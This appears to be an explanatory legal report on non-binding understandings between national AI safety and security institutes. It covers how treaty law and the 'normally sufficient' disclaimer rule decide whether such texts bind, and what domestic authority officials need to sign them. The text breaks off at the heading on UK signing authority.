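# Non-binding understandings between AI safety institutes: their legal effect and how they can be carried out in domestic law

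## What the AI institutes have signed and the legal terms needed to judge it

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. They look mainly for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The British and American governments announced their institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes now cooperate under memoranda of understanding, joint statements and the founding text of an international network with ten members. The governments did not intend these documents to be legally binding. Any effect the documents can still have depends first on what the institutes have the power to do.

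### What the institutes are and what they can require

The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, limited the institute's work to serious risks with security implications and expressly excluded bias and freedom of speech. AISI was still part of DSIT in April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

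The US institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is the name on the institute's recent agreements with developers and the one most readers will see. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Foreign partners should therefore not expect it to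 sign anything that looks like a step toward regulating American companies.

CAISI's institutional position is weak. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials told AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. As of May 2026, Congress had not given it a permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The executive branch can therefore change the name, mission and chain of command of one party to these understandings without new legislation.

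Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. AISI also receives models before release under voluntary agreements, although The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to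 CAISI, and that AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. The head of the Korean institute has described it as a guide and not a regulator.

Governments can compel AI companies to act, but they have mostly given that power to bodies other than the AI institutes. In 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary approach. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department formally decided to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that CAISI, although part of that department, was only peripherally involved. A memorandum with CAISI therefore covers the officials who measure models but not those who can stop a model's export.

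The European Union is the main exception. The European Commission represents it in the international network and also enforces the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them.

### The UK-US memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Donelan later told Parliament that they had signed on behalf of the UK and the US (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The parties were thus the two governments, although the institutes are responsible for the work.

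The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes the memorandum's key elements and repeatedly uses the verb "intend." The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind the tests. They also intend to collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The governments intend to work with other countries on international standards for AI safety testing. Only the joint test has a stated minimum number, and the institutes could run it without asking any developer for special access because the model was to be publicly accessible.

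The institutes also intend to share information across the full range of their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts." National law would restrict them whatever the memorandum said. The reference to contracts matters more, because the institutes get much of the information worth sharing through agreements with developers. If CAISI has promised a company to keep a test result confidential, the memorandum does not entitle AISI to see it. The terms developers negotiate can therefore limit what the two governments tell each other, and a drafter who wants the institutes to share results has to start by making sure the testing agreements allow it.

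Publicity for the memorandum was worded less cautiously than the summary. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says that the partnership "will take effect immediately" and that the two countries will share vital information about models. In it, Donelan calls the document an agreement. This wording adds no activities to those listed in the summary. A wider UK-US memorandum of September 2025, the Technology Prosperity Deal, also provides for cooperation between the two institutes.

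### The Network and the other arrangements

The international network began with a statement at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordination in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the statement as the network's founding document. However, signing it did not determine membership. Germany and Italy signed but were not among the founding members. Kenya had not signed, but it took the last place after Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, announced the list in September 2024. A treaty would normally contain rules on who may join and how, but for this network an announcement was enough.

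The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some had no institute at the time, so the mission statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also refers to "government mandated offices". At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a joint statement on risk assessment, the results of a first joint testing exercise, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound.

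After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and the UK became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. Members disagree about the purpose of the work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the aim as public trust, which the minister regards as a condition for wide use of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Members with such different aims can work together under a non-binding arrangement because none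 of them has to accept another's reading of a common obligation.

Pairs of governments have also made their own arrangements, and Britain and Canada have the longest series. Their departments signed a memorandum on computing power in January 2024 (UK government, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, 2024), and their ministers agreed a partnership on the science of AI safety that May (UK government, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, 2024). The renewal of October 2026 is more ambitious and closer to intelligence work. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will collaborate on compatible security standards and pass sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

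The documents were signed at different levels. Ministers signed the memorandum between the British and Australian institutes, described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Canadian and Korean institutes appear to have signed theirs in their own names, based on a release from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Norway, which is outside the Network, chose a joint statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers defense and computing power as well as security. The table below includes Japan, Singapore and the EU through the Seoul Statement and the Network.

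| Date | Instrument | Who signed or agreed it | Subject | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 (published) | UK-Canada memorandum on AI compute | The two countries' technology and industry departments | Computing power for AI research | UK government |
| 1 April 2024 | UK-US memorandum on AI safety | Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo | Shared testing methods, a joint test, research, information | UK government |
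| 20 May 2024 | UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership | Michelle Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne | Secondments, access to UK computing power, joint research | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Cooperation on AI safety science | UK government |
| 21 November 2024 | Mission statement founding the Network | Institutes and offices of the ten members | Joint work on safety science and evaluation | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
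| December 2025 | Renaming of the Network | The members, meeting in San Diego | Focus on the science of measurement; UK as coordinator | UK government |
| 25 May 2026 | UK-Australia memorandum | Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton | Information on capabilities, evaluation practice, staff exchanges | DSIT |
| 8 July 2026 (announced) | Canada-Korea memorandum | The two institutes | Information, evaluation standards, synthetic content | ISED |
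| 13 October 2026 | Renewed UK-Canada partnership | The two governments | Security standards, information sharing, technical exchanges | Cabinet Office |
| 12 November 2026 | UK-Norway joint statement of intent | The two governments | Compute, defense, AI security, international governance | Cabinet Office |

### The legal terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies this area of law, a document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. A document headed "memorandum of understanding" can therefore be a treaty if the states that made it intended to take on legal obligations.

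American lawyers also use "treaty" in a narrower sense, for an agreement that the US Constitution allows the President to make only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Most of the country's binding international agreements are instead executive agreements, which the President makes under a statute, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. The distinction matters mainly within the United States, since both kinds bind the country internationally.

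A non-binding understanding is a written arrangement between governments or their agencies that the parties do not intend to be legally binding. A government that ignores one does not break international law by doing so, though the other side may be less helpful next time. Soft law is a broader term for commitments that officials take seriously even though they are not legally required to keep them. Here it refers mainly to commitments between executive officials of different countries.

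A regulatory network is a group of national agencies that meet regularly and coordinate policy directly, usually without a treaty. Central banks and bank supervisors do this in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where they agree on how much capital banks should hold. The AI institutes' Network has the same form but less reach, because bank supervisors can apply what they agree to the banks under their authority, while most of the institutes have no authority over companies.

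Whether a document binds a country toward other countries is separate from whether it changes anyone's legal position inside that country. The UK can ratify a treaty that its courts will not enforce until Parliament legislates, and US courts treat some treaties the same way until Congress acts. EU law is more direct, because agreements the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states.

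The opposite case matters more for the institutes. Suppose two of them adopt a testing method in a non-binding understanding, and an agency with the necessary powers later writes that method into a regulation. Companies must then follow the method, but their duty comes from the regulation, so a company that objects will argue about the agency's powers under domestic law, not about the understanding.

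A domestic measure can also bind only the government's own staff. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Officials had to carry out the instruction, but developers could choose not to take part, and the order's closing provisions give nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

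### Three sample clauses

Three invented clauses, in the style of the UK-US memorandum, make it possible to try these distinctions on a concrete text:

- Clause A: The institutes intend to share the results of their model tests with each other within 14 days.
- Clause B: The institutes intend to use a common method for testing models.
- Clause C: The institutes expect developers to give them access to a new model 30 days before its release.

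All of them would fit on one page of a memorandum, and none would be binding in international law, but they differ in who has to change their conduct.

Clause A concerns the institutes' own files. In the simplest case, a director can tell the staff to send the report without involving anyone outside the institute. But test results often contain information that a developer gave in confidence, and CAISI's agreements with developers also allow for testing in classified settings. A director cannot release either kind of material to a foreign government just because a memorandum sets a deadline. Clause A would need the same reference to laws and contracts as the 2024 memorandum, and the 14-day deadline would then apply only to results that the institute was already free to share.

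Clause B is the easiest to carry out. It concerns the institutes' own methods, so it doesn't require companies' consent or disclose their secrets. The shared approach to evaluations in the UK-US memorandum is already a looser version of it, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the practices the Network has agreed on so far. The obstacles are limited money and staff, and scientific disagreement. Legal difficulty arises only if someone with regulatory power later requires companies to use the method.

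Clause C is about the conduct of private companies, which have signed nothing. The institutes can state an expectation, but most of them have no legal means of making a developer meet it. Executive Order 14409 is the closest real text, and it is weaker than the invented clause. Its period is "up to 30 days," so 30 days is the maximum. The period is counted back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. The President also ruled out reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Outsiders could not readily check the scheme's terms, because the White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House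 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the next month. The order provides for access by the US federal government but not by foreign institutes, so AISI would still need the developer's agreement to see the same model.

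## How to tell whether a text is legally binding

Whether a text signed by two governments is legally binding depends on what they intended. They can create treaty obligations in a one-page memorandum, and they can also sign a formal declaration that binds neither of them. Lawyers look for that intention in the wording, the circumstances of the signing and what the governments did later.

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law." It may be one document or several related ones. The definition does not mention intention, but the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that prepared the draft, understood intention to be part of the phrase "governed by international law." The UK is a party to the Convention. The US never ratified it, but accepts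 much of it as customary law, the practices states follow because they regard them as legally required. The Convention covers only agreements between states, though broadly the same rules apply to agreements with international organizations such as the EU.

### The test in steps

A drafter should first check who is making the commitments. A promise by one government alone is not an agreement, and a contract between an institute and a developer is not a treaty, because domestic law governs it. Texts between two institutes are harder to classify, since institutes are not states. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) contains the US State Department's rules for deciding which documents count as international agreements that agencies must report. Under section 181.2 of title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a party may be a state, a state agency or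 an intergovernmental organization. An agreement that an agency makes in its own name can therefore count, so CAISI cannot keep a text non-binding simply by signing it itself.

The parties must also intend to be legally bound under international law. If they intend to be bound but the text does not specify the governing law, the State Department presumes that international law applies. It cites the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as an example of a text that was not intended to be legally binding. In it, Western and Soviet-bloc governments made long and serious commitments on security and human rights but gave them only political and moral weight.

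Specific wording is evidence that the parties intended to be bound. The State Department gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one too vague to bind, because nobody could tell whether a government had kept it. But vagueness is not conclusive, since Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter, on economic and social cooperation, are about as general and are binding.

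The State Department also considers whether an arrangement is significant, and it excludes trivial undertakings even when they are written in legal language. Its examples of arrangements that may be significant enough include continuing scientific or technical cooperation that involves exchanging information or pooling data. This closely matches what the institutes do, so their arrangements are not exempt from the rules just because the work is technical. The Vienna Convention has no significance threshold, so a minor written agreement between two states can be a treaty in international law even if the State Department does not count it as an international agreement for its own purposes.

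The next step is to read the verbs and the final clauses, which set out how a text takes effect, ends and deals with disputes. The UK Foreign Office has long had a house style for this and publishes its guidance as *Treaties and MOUs* (UK government, 2022). An earlier edition described a memorandum of understanding as recording commitments in wording that "expresses an intention that it is not to be legally binding." *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), a presentation by a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, sets out the vocabulary in two columns. These columns largely match an older list by Aust in *Engelsk traktat- og MOU-terminologi* (2013), which the Danish foreign ministry reproduces for its staff. The table below gives the main pairs.

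| Element | Wording that suggests a treaty | Wording that suggests a non-binding text |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides | Parties | Participants |
| Main verbs | shall, agree, undertake | will, decide, intend to |
| What they have made | agreement | arrangement, understanding |
| What they take on | obligations | commitments |
| What they gain | rights | benefits |
| Start | enter into force | come into effect, come into operation |
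| Language versions | authentic, authoritative | equally valid |
| Signature line | Done at | Signed at |
| Disputes | arbitration or a court | consultation, diplomatic channels |

These conventions are useful only if both sides share them. Australia broadly does. Its foreign ministry, DFAT, reserves "agree" for treaties and uses "decide" or "jointly determine" elsewhere. But as Hill points out, some states avoid the title "memorandum of understanding", and others use it for binding instruments too. A British negotiator who writes "will" to signal that a text is non-binding therefore risks a foreign partner reading it as binding. A sentence stating explicitly that the text is not legally binding would remove that risk.

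The last step is to look at what the governments did after signing. They may have registered the text with the United Nations, as the Charter requires for treaties, or described it in later letters as binding. Such conduct matters most when the wording is unclear.

### Why the title does not decide

The International Court of Justice has applied this approach to documents with modest titles. *What distinguishes a legally binding agreement from a non-legally binding instrument?*, a paper by the Court's registrar, Gautier, compares the main cases.

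In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), Greece relied on a joint communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued in Brussels in 1975. It said they had "decided" that the two countries should resolve their seabed dispute through the Court. The judges accepted that a communiqué can be a treaty, and they examined the terms of this one and the circumstances of the meeting. They concluded that the prime ministers had not made an immediate and unconditional commitment that would let Greece bring the case alone. As Gautier notes, the Court did not need to go further, so it never decided whether the communiqué was a treaty.

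In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the Court reached the opposite conclusion about minutes of a meeting that the two foreign ministers had signed in 1990. The minutes provided that Saudi Arabia would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the two states could take their territorial dispute to the Court on a formula they had already accepted. Bahrain's minister later maintained that he had meant to sign only a political statement. The Court held that he could not say so after signing a text that recorded commitments by his government. Gautier attributes the different result to the precision of the minutes, which contained a time frame and agreed terms for the submission that the communiqué lacked. The case shows that a signed meeting record can bind a state even if the minister who signed it says he meant it only as a political statement.

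In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the Court held that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty. The two governments had agreed in it in 2009 not to object to each other's submissions to a United Nations commission on the outer limits of their continental shelves. The memorandum contained a clause on entry into force, and Kenya had registered it with the United Nations, to which Somalia did not object for almost five years. The Court considered separately what the memorandum required, and rejected Kenya's argument that it committed the two states to settle their maritime boundary by some method other than going to court.

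Treaty vocabulary can also be weak evidence that a text is binding. In 2002, China and the Southeast Asian states signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. It had a preamble, foreign ministers signed it, and the signatories, which it called "Parties," undertook to resolve disputes peacefully. An arbitral tribunal nevertheless decided in 2015 that the declaration was a political document, because of its purpose and the circumstances of its adoption. Gautier is not entirely convinced, because the paragraph on disputes uses mandatory language. His doubt seems fair, and it shows why a drafter should not leave a tribunal to weigh conflicting signals.

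### Stated intention and the rest of the evidence

Some lawyers give most weight to what the governments intended. Others prefer an objective reading, in which a text's status depends on its terms and subject matter, whatever the signatories intended. The most extreme version of the objective view holds that no agreement can be non-binding. The Dutch scholar Jan Klabbers wrote in 1995 (quoted in Gautier) that "commitments, once consented to, are by definition legal commitments." State practice has gone against him, since governments regularly sign texts that they all treat as political. The EU's Court of Justice also used the expression "non-binding agreement" in *Council v. Commission* (2016).

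The Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, adopted guidelines on binding and non-binding agreements in 2020. The guidelines recognize that states use both approaches, and they advise governments to specify a text's status so that the choice of approach does not matter. They define an agreement as mutual consent to "a commitment regarding future behavior," which need not be a legal commitment. The International Law Commission's rapporteur quotes this definition in a report that the United Nations published in 2025.

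The International Law Commission is preparing its own guidance. Its rapporteur on the subject, Mathias Forteau, began with *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2024), and in 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reproduces them beside Forteau's original proposals. Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. They may state their intention expressly, and if they do not, a reader has to infer it from all the relevant elements together. The Commission will not consider its list of those elements until 2027.

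Draft conclusion 5 concerns the disclaimer, the sentence in which governments declare that a text is not binding. Forteau had proposed that such a statement be "sufficient" to identify their intention, and the Commission changed this to "normally sufficient." Speaking as chair of the Commission's drafting committee, Fife (2026) explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that other provisions might contradict the disclaimer, for instance by sending disputes to a court. Some members also feared that governments would rely on the disclaimer to avoid being bound while writing obligations into the rest of the text. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, had opposed any such qualification in the debate. He argued that if governments have clearly stated their intention, considering other evidence undermines it.

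Oyarzábal's rule would be simpler to apply, but the Commission's wording is closer to how courts work. It also poses little difficulty for a careful drafter, because a disclaimer is at risk only when something else in the same text contradicts it. The draft conclusions are not binding, and the Commission can still change them.

A text with no disclaimer is much more likely to be found binding, as a tribunal showed in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) between Rwanda and the United Kingdom. The two governments began their asylum scheme in 2022 with an expressly non-binding memorandum, then signed a treaty in December 2023 that entered into force in April 2024. After a change of government that July, Britain abandoned the scheme and asked Rwanda to give up further payments. In a diplomatic note of 13 November 2024, Britain proposed not making the £50 million payments due in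 April 2025 and April 2026, and said that the note and Rwanda's reply would "place on record the understanding of our two Governments." Rwanda replied the next day that "the proposed arrangements" were acceptable, but it later claimed the money.

"Understanding" and "arrangements" are in the non-binding column of the British table. The British note repeated almost word for word a formula from the 2022 notes on financing the non-binding memorandum. The tribunal found that the text of the two notes did not settle whether they were binding, so it examined how they had come about. The ministers had discussed the plan by telephone in October, and a Rwandan official had recorded that the note, once Rwanda approved it, "would be legally binding for both parties." Rwanda had proposed a draft under which Britain would make no further payments. It then did not object about the payments until February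 2025, after Britain had announced measures against it over the conflict in eastern Congo. By a majority, the tribunal held that the notes had amended a binding agreement and that Rwanda could not withdraw its consent alone. Abdel Wahab, the arbitrator appointed by Rwanda, dissented. *Dissenting and Separate Opinion* (Abdel Wahab 2026) treats the exchange of notes under the Vienna Convention as a separate issue.

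The award's lesson for the institutes is narrow, because the notes changed an agreement that was already binding. Under the State Department's rules, too, a modification of an international agreement is itself an international agreement. A memorandum between institutes with no underlying treaty is less likely to be found binding. But if AISI and CAISI ever write "arrangements" that adjust a binding agreement, for example on handling classified information, the mild wording may not keep the new text non-binding. Their emails, call notes and drafts could also become evidence.

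The effect of later conduct is also disputed. In Rwanda's case, it confirmed what the governments had meant in November 2024. Oyarzábal doubts that conduct can also turn a text that was non-binding at signature into a treaty. He thinks governments may take on a new obligation through their practice, but that it would exist separately from the text. On his view, an institute could share its test results punctually for years without that alone changing the status of the memorandum.

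### The Technology Prosperity Deal memorandum

The UK government's note on the April 2024 memorandum summarizes its main elements but does not reproduce its final clauses. The wider US-UK memorandum of September 2025 is better for a close reading because the White House has published its full text as the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and one item concerns CAISI and AISI.

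The opening names the two governments as "Participants" who "have reached the following understandings." A treaty would usually use "have agreed as follows." Both wording choices follow British practice. These choices alone don't settle whether the text is binding, because the two parties are states and could have made a treaty.

The operative verb throughout is "intend to." This is more cautious than "will," which British drafters commonly use in non-binding texts but which an American or a tribunal might read as a promise. The lists of activities are also worded cautiously, with focus areas that "are intended to include" or "are expected to include" particular items. Some of these items are precise. In the nuclear section, the governments aim for reactor design reviews within two years and independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. That date describes the goal of collaboration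 that the governments only expect to undertake, so it does not point toward an obligation as it would if it stood alone.

The item on the institutes is much less specific. It refers to "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and AISI by working toward best practices in measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. It sets no deadline or minimum number of activities, and it does not mention sharing test results. The 2024 memorandum did provide for one joint test. The newer text would fail the State Department's specificity criterion even without the word "intend."

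Under the disclaimer in its third part, the memorandum "is not intended to constitute or create any legally binding obligations." The governments did not limit this to international law, which rules out an argument that they made a contract under domestic law. Fife explained that the Commission's definition of a non-binding agreement leaves open the possibility of binding effects under a participant's domestic law, while the State Department does not treat a text as non-binding if it creates legal rights or obligations under either international or domestic law. The memorandum also leaves existing agreements between the two countries unchanged, so neither side could easily use it to claim an amendment of the kind Britain obtained from Rwanda. It commits no money and has no clause on disputes.

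Unusually, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" in formalizing and carrying out a separate Economic Prosperity Deal. It gives no date, no measure of progress and no procedure for deciding whether the condition is met. This would be poor drafting in a treaty, because the parties could not be sure when their obligations began, but in a non-binding text it gives each government political leverage. It also left room for the US to pause the deal later. A ministerial working group was to meet within six months of the operative date, so the rest of the timetable is uncertain too.

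Either side may end the memorandum by written notice. If they cannot agree on a date, the discontinuation "is expected to commence" 180 days after notice. Non-binding texts can include notice periods, just as treaties can, and Hill's samples of non-binding wording contain similar clauses with six months' notice. The period has a practical purpose, which is to give officials time to finish joint projects and bring staff home.

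The signature block also follows the British model, with "Signed at Chequers" and no "Done at." Every part of the memorandum is consistent with the disclaimer. In such a case, what the Commission calls "normally sufficient" is in practice sufficient, and it is hard to see how a tribunal could find that the memorandum is a treaty.

### Classifying the sample clauses

Clause A, on sharing test results within 14 days, is the closest of the three sample clauses to an obligation. It specifies who acts, what they deliver and by when, and it covers the kind of continuing technical cooperation that the State Department may consider significant. It is non-binding because the institutes only "intend" to share. If a drafter replaced "intend to" with "will" and left out the disclaimer, a court would have to decide from the surrounding evidence whether the clause was binding, and the firm deadline would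 suggest that it was.

Clause B, on a common testing method, is non-binding on both grounds. It uses the same verb, and it does not specify the method, the models or the start date, so nobody could say when the institutes had failed to follow it. A later technical annex could supply those details and make the clause more useful to scientists without making it binding, provided that the annex kept to the same language and referred back to the disclaimer.

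Clause C, on access to new models before release, is different because neither institute commits itself to any future behavior. By the Inter-American definition, it is therefore hardly an agreement. Changing "expect" to "require" would not help, because two governments cannot impose duties on a company by signing a treaty. They could only promise each other to pass laws that require access.

Only clause A can become a workable treaty obligation with a modest redraft. After an opening that names the two governments as "the Parties" and records that they "have agreed as follows," it could read:

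- Each Party shall give the other the results of every test that its institute completes on an AI model, within 14 days of completing the test. This obligation does not apply where the Party's law, or a contract between its institute and a developer, prohibits disclosure.
- This Agreement shall enter into force on signature. Either Party may terminate it by giving six months' written notice.

Besides changing the verb to "shall", the drafter has to remove the disclaimer, since keeping both would create the contradiction that worried the Commission. The exception for laws and contracts also becomes much more important, because under the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Without the exception, the US would breach the agreement each time CAISI kept a confidentiality promise to a developer. But the exception is wide enough to defeat the purpose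 of the clause if the institutes keep signing restrictive contracts, so a serious drafter would want to limit it.

Governments can also try to make a single clause binding and leave the rest of the document political. Santalova mentions two regional codes of conduct on maritime security, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code, which are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. Forteau thinks a binding provision makes the whole text a treaty, though he has promised to deal with these exceptions in his commentary. Until the Commission settles the point, it would be cleaner to put the binding clause in a separate document.

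If clause A were binding, a late report would breach international law. Britain could demand performance or claim a remedy, but it could not take the US to an international court without US consent. Making the clause binding would also trigger rules on signing authority and reporting that may not apply to the non-binding version.

### What a non-binding text can still do in international law

A text that creates no obligation may still have some legal consequences, because it can attach to existing rules of international law. A paper for the Council of Europe calls such rules "legal hooks". Lawyers accept some hooks much more readily than others.

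The best-established legal effect of a non-binding text is its use in interpreting a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take account of how the parties have applied a treaty since they made it, and according to Fife, some Commission members stressed that an agreement need not be binding to count as such practice. In the 1992 arbitration between the US and the UK over charges at Heathrow Airport, the tribunal used a memorandum of understanding to help interpret the two countries' air services treaty, but not as a source of separate rights. This effect is mostly hypothetical for the institutes because they have no treaty on model testing to interpret. If their governments concluded one and left "evaluation" or "advanced model" undefined, the institutes' joint papers would be an obvious place to look for the meaning.

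Good faith is more contested. Governments should negotiate and carry out their understandings honestly, but it is disputed whether good faith legally requires them to do what a non-binding text describes, or at least to explain a departure from it. The International Court of Justice held in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith is not itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. Santalova reports caution within the Commission about how the principle applies to non-binding agreements. If good faith made every failure to follow such an agreement a breach, the distinction between these agreements and treaties would disappear.

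Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear statement that another state has relied on to its detriment. Suppose AISI closed its biological-weapons testing program because CAISI had repeatedly assured it that American results would always arrive within 14 days. Britain might then argue that the US could not stop sending them. The argument would be weak, because a disclaimer makes it hard to show that anyone was entitled to rely on the assurance as a legal commitment. The International Court of Justice applied the requirements strictly in *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018). Chile had repeatedly declared over decades that it was willing to negotiate Bolivia's access to the sea, but the Court found no estoppel because Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position to its detriment. Commission members were also cautious about estoppel in 2026, according to Santalova.

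Non-binding texts can also contribute to customary law or serve as a first draft of a treaty. Custom requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Ten members cooperate under texts that mostly express intentions, which is evidence that they do not believe the law requires them to. The texts are more likely to serve as a first draft, because negotiators can later turn tested wording into obligations, as Britain and Rwanda did when they replaced their 2022 memorandum with a treaty.

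## Who may sign for an institute and what must be reported

Officials need authority under domestic law to sign even a non-binding understanding, and some must also send the text to the legislature or publish it. The EU has the strictest rules on authority and the United States has the strictest on reporting, while Britain's requirements for both are light.

### Authority in the United States

CAISI has no statute of its own and must rely on powers granted to other bodies. Two 2024 bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, would have given a federal AI testing center its own statute, but neither became law. Congress often attaches technology provisions to its annual defense authorization act, so a drafter should check the latest one before citing any authority for CAISI.

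The US institute relies on NIST's powers. Under section 272 of title 15 of the US Code, the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, may take the actions needed to carry out NIST's functions. These include keeping American measurement standards compatible with those of other nations, and cooperating with foreign governments and international organizations to establish standard practices and voluntary standards. Section 278h-1, which Congress added through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, directs NIST to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI. Neither section mentions memoranda, but a power to cooperate with other governments would be of little use if officials could not write down their joint plans.

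Clause B, the common testing method, matches these provisions almost word for word. Clause A, sharing results within 14 days, rests on the more general power to cooperate. The Trade Secrets Act limits this sharing by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authorization, which a memorandum with a foreign institute does not provide. For clause C, NIST has no power to require access. A presidential order such as Executive Order 14409 can assign work to agencies only within the powers they already have.

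Section 272 gives these functions to the Secretary and NIST's director, so the head of CAISI should have a written delegation before signing anything. The Secretary signed the 2024 memorandum with Britain herself, so no delegation was needed. The Commerce Department also has internal rules. NOAA, its weather and oceans agency, lists Department Administrative Order 218-4 and State Department guidance on non-binding documents among its references for international agreements. A CAISI lawyer could reasonably start with those two texts.

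According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), every statement of authority that the State Department published for non-binding instruments through July 2026 relied on Article II of the Constitution alone. The department's list of non-binding instruments reported to Congress on 30 January 2026 contains the standard wording. Under that wording, the authority comes from the President's power to represent the nation in foreign affairs, which agencies exercise "on a day-to-day basis" under his supervision and in consultation with the Secretary of State. Galbraith and Zaring likewise argue in *Soft Law as Foreign Relations Law* (2014) that the President's authority extends to the agencies that act for him.

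The State Department is more specific about binding agreements. For an agreement with Cameroon on sharing specimens, its February 2026 list cites two provisions of the US Code, one of them on science and technology agreements. CAISI would do well to likewise cite the NIST provisions, even for a non-binding text, because a general power to conduct diplomacy does not give an agency money for joint tests or settle whether the work belongs to NIST.

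### Authority in the United Kingdom

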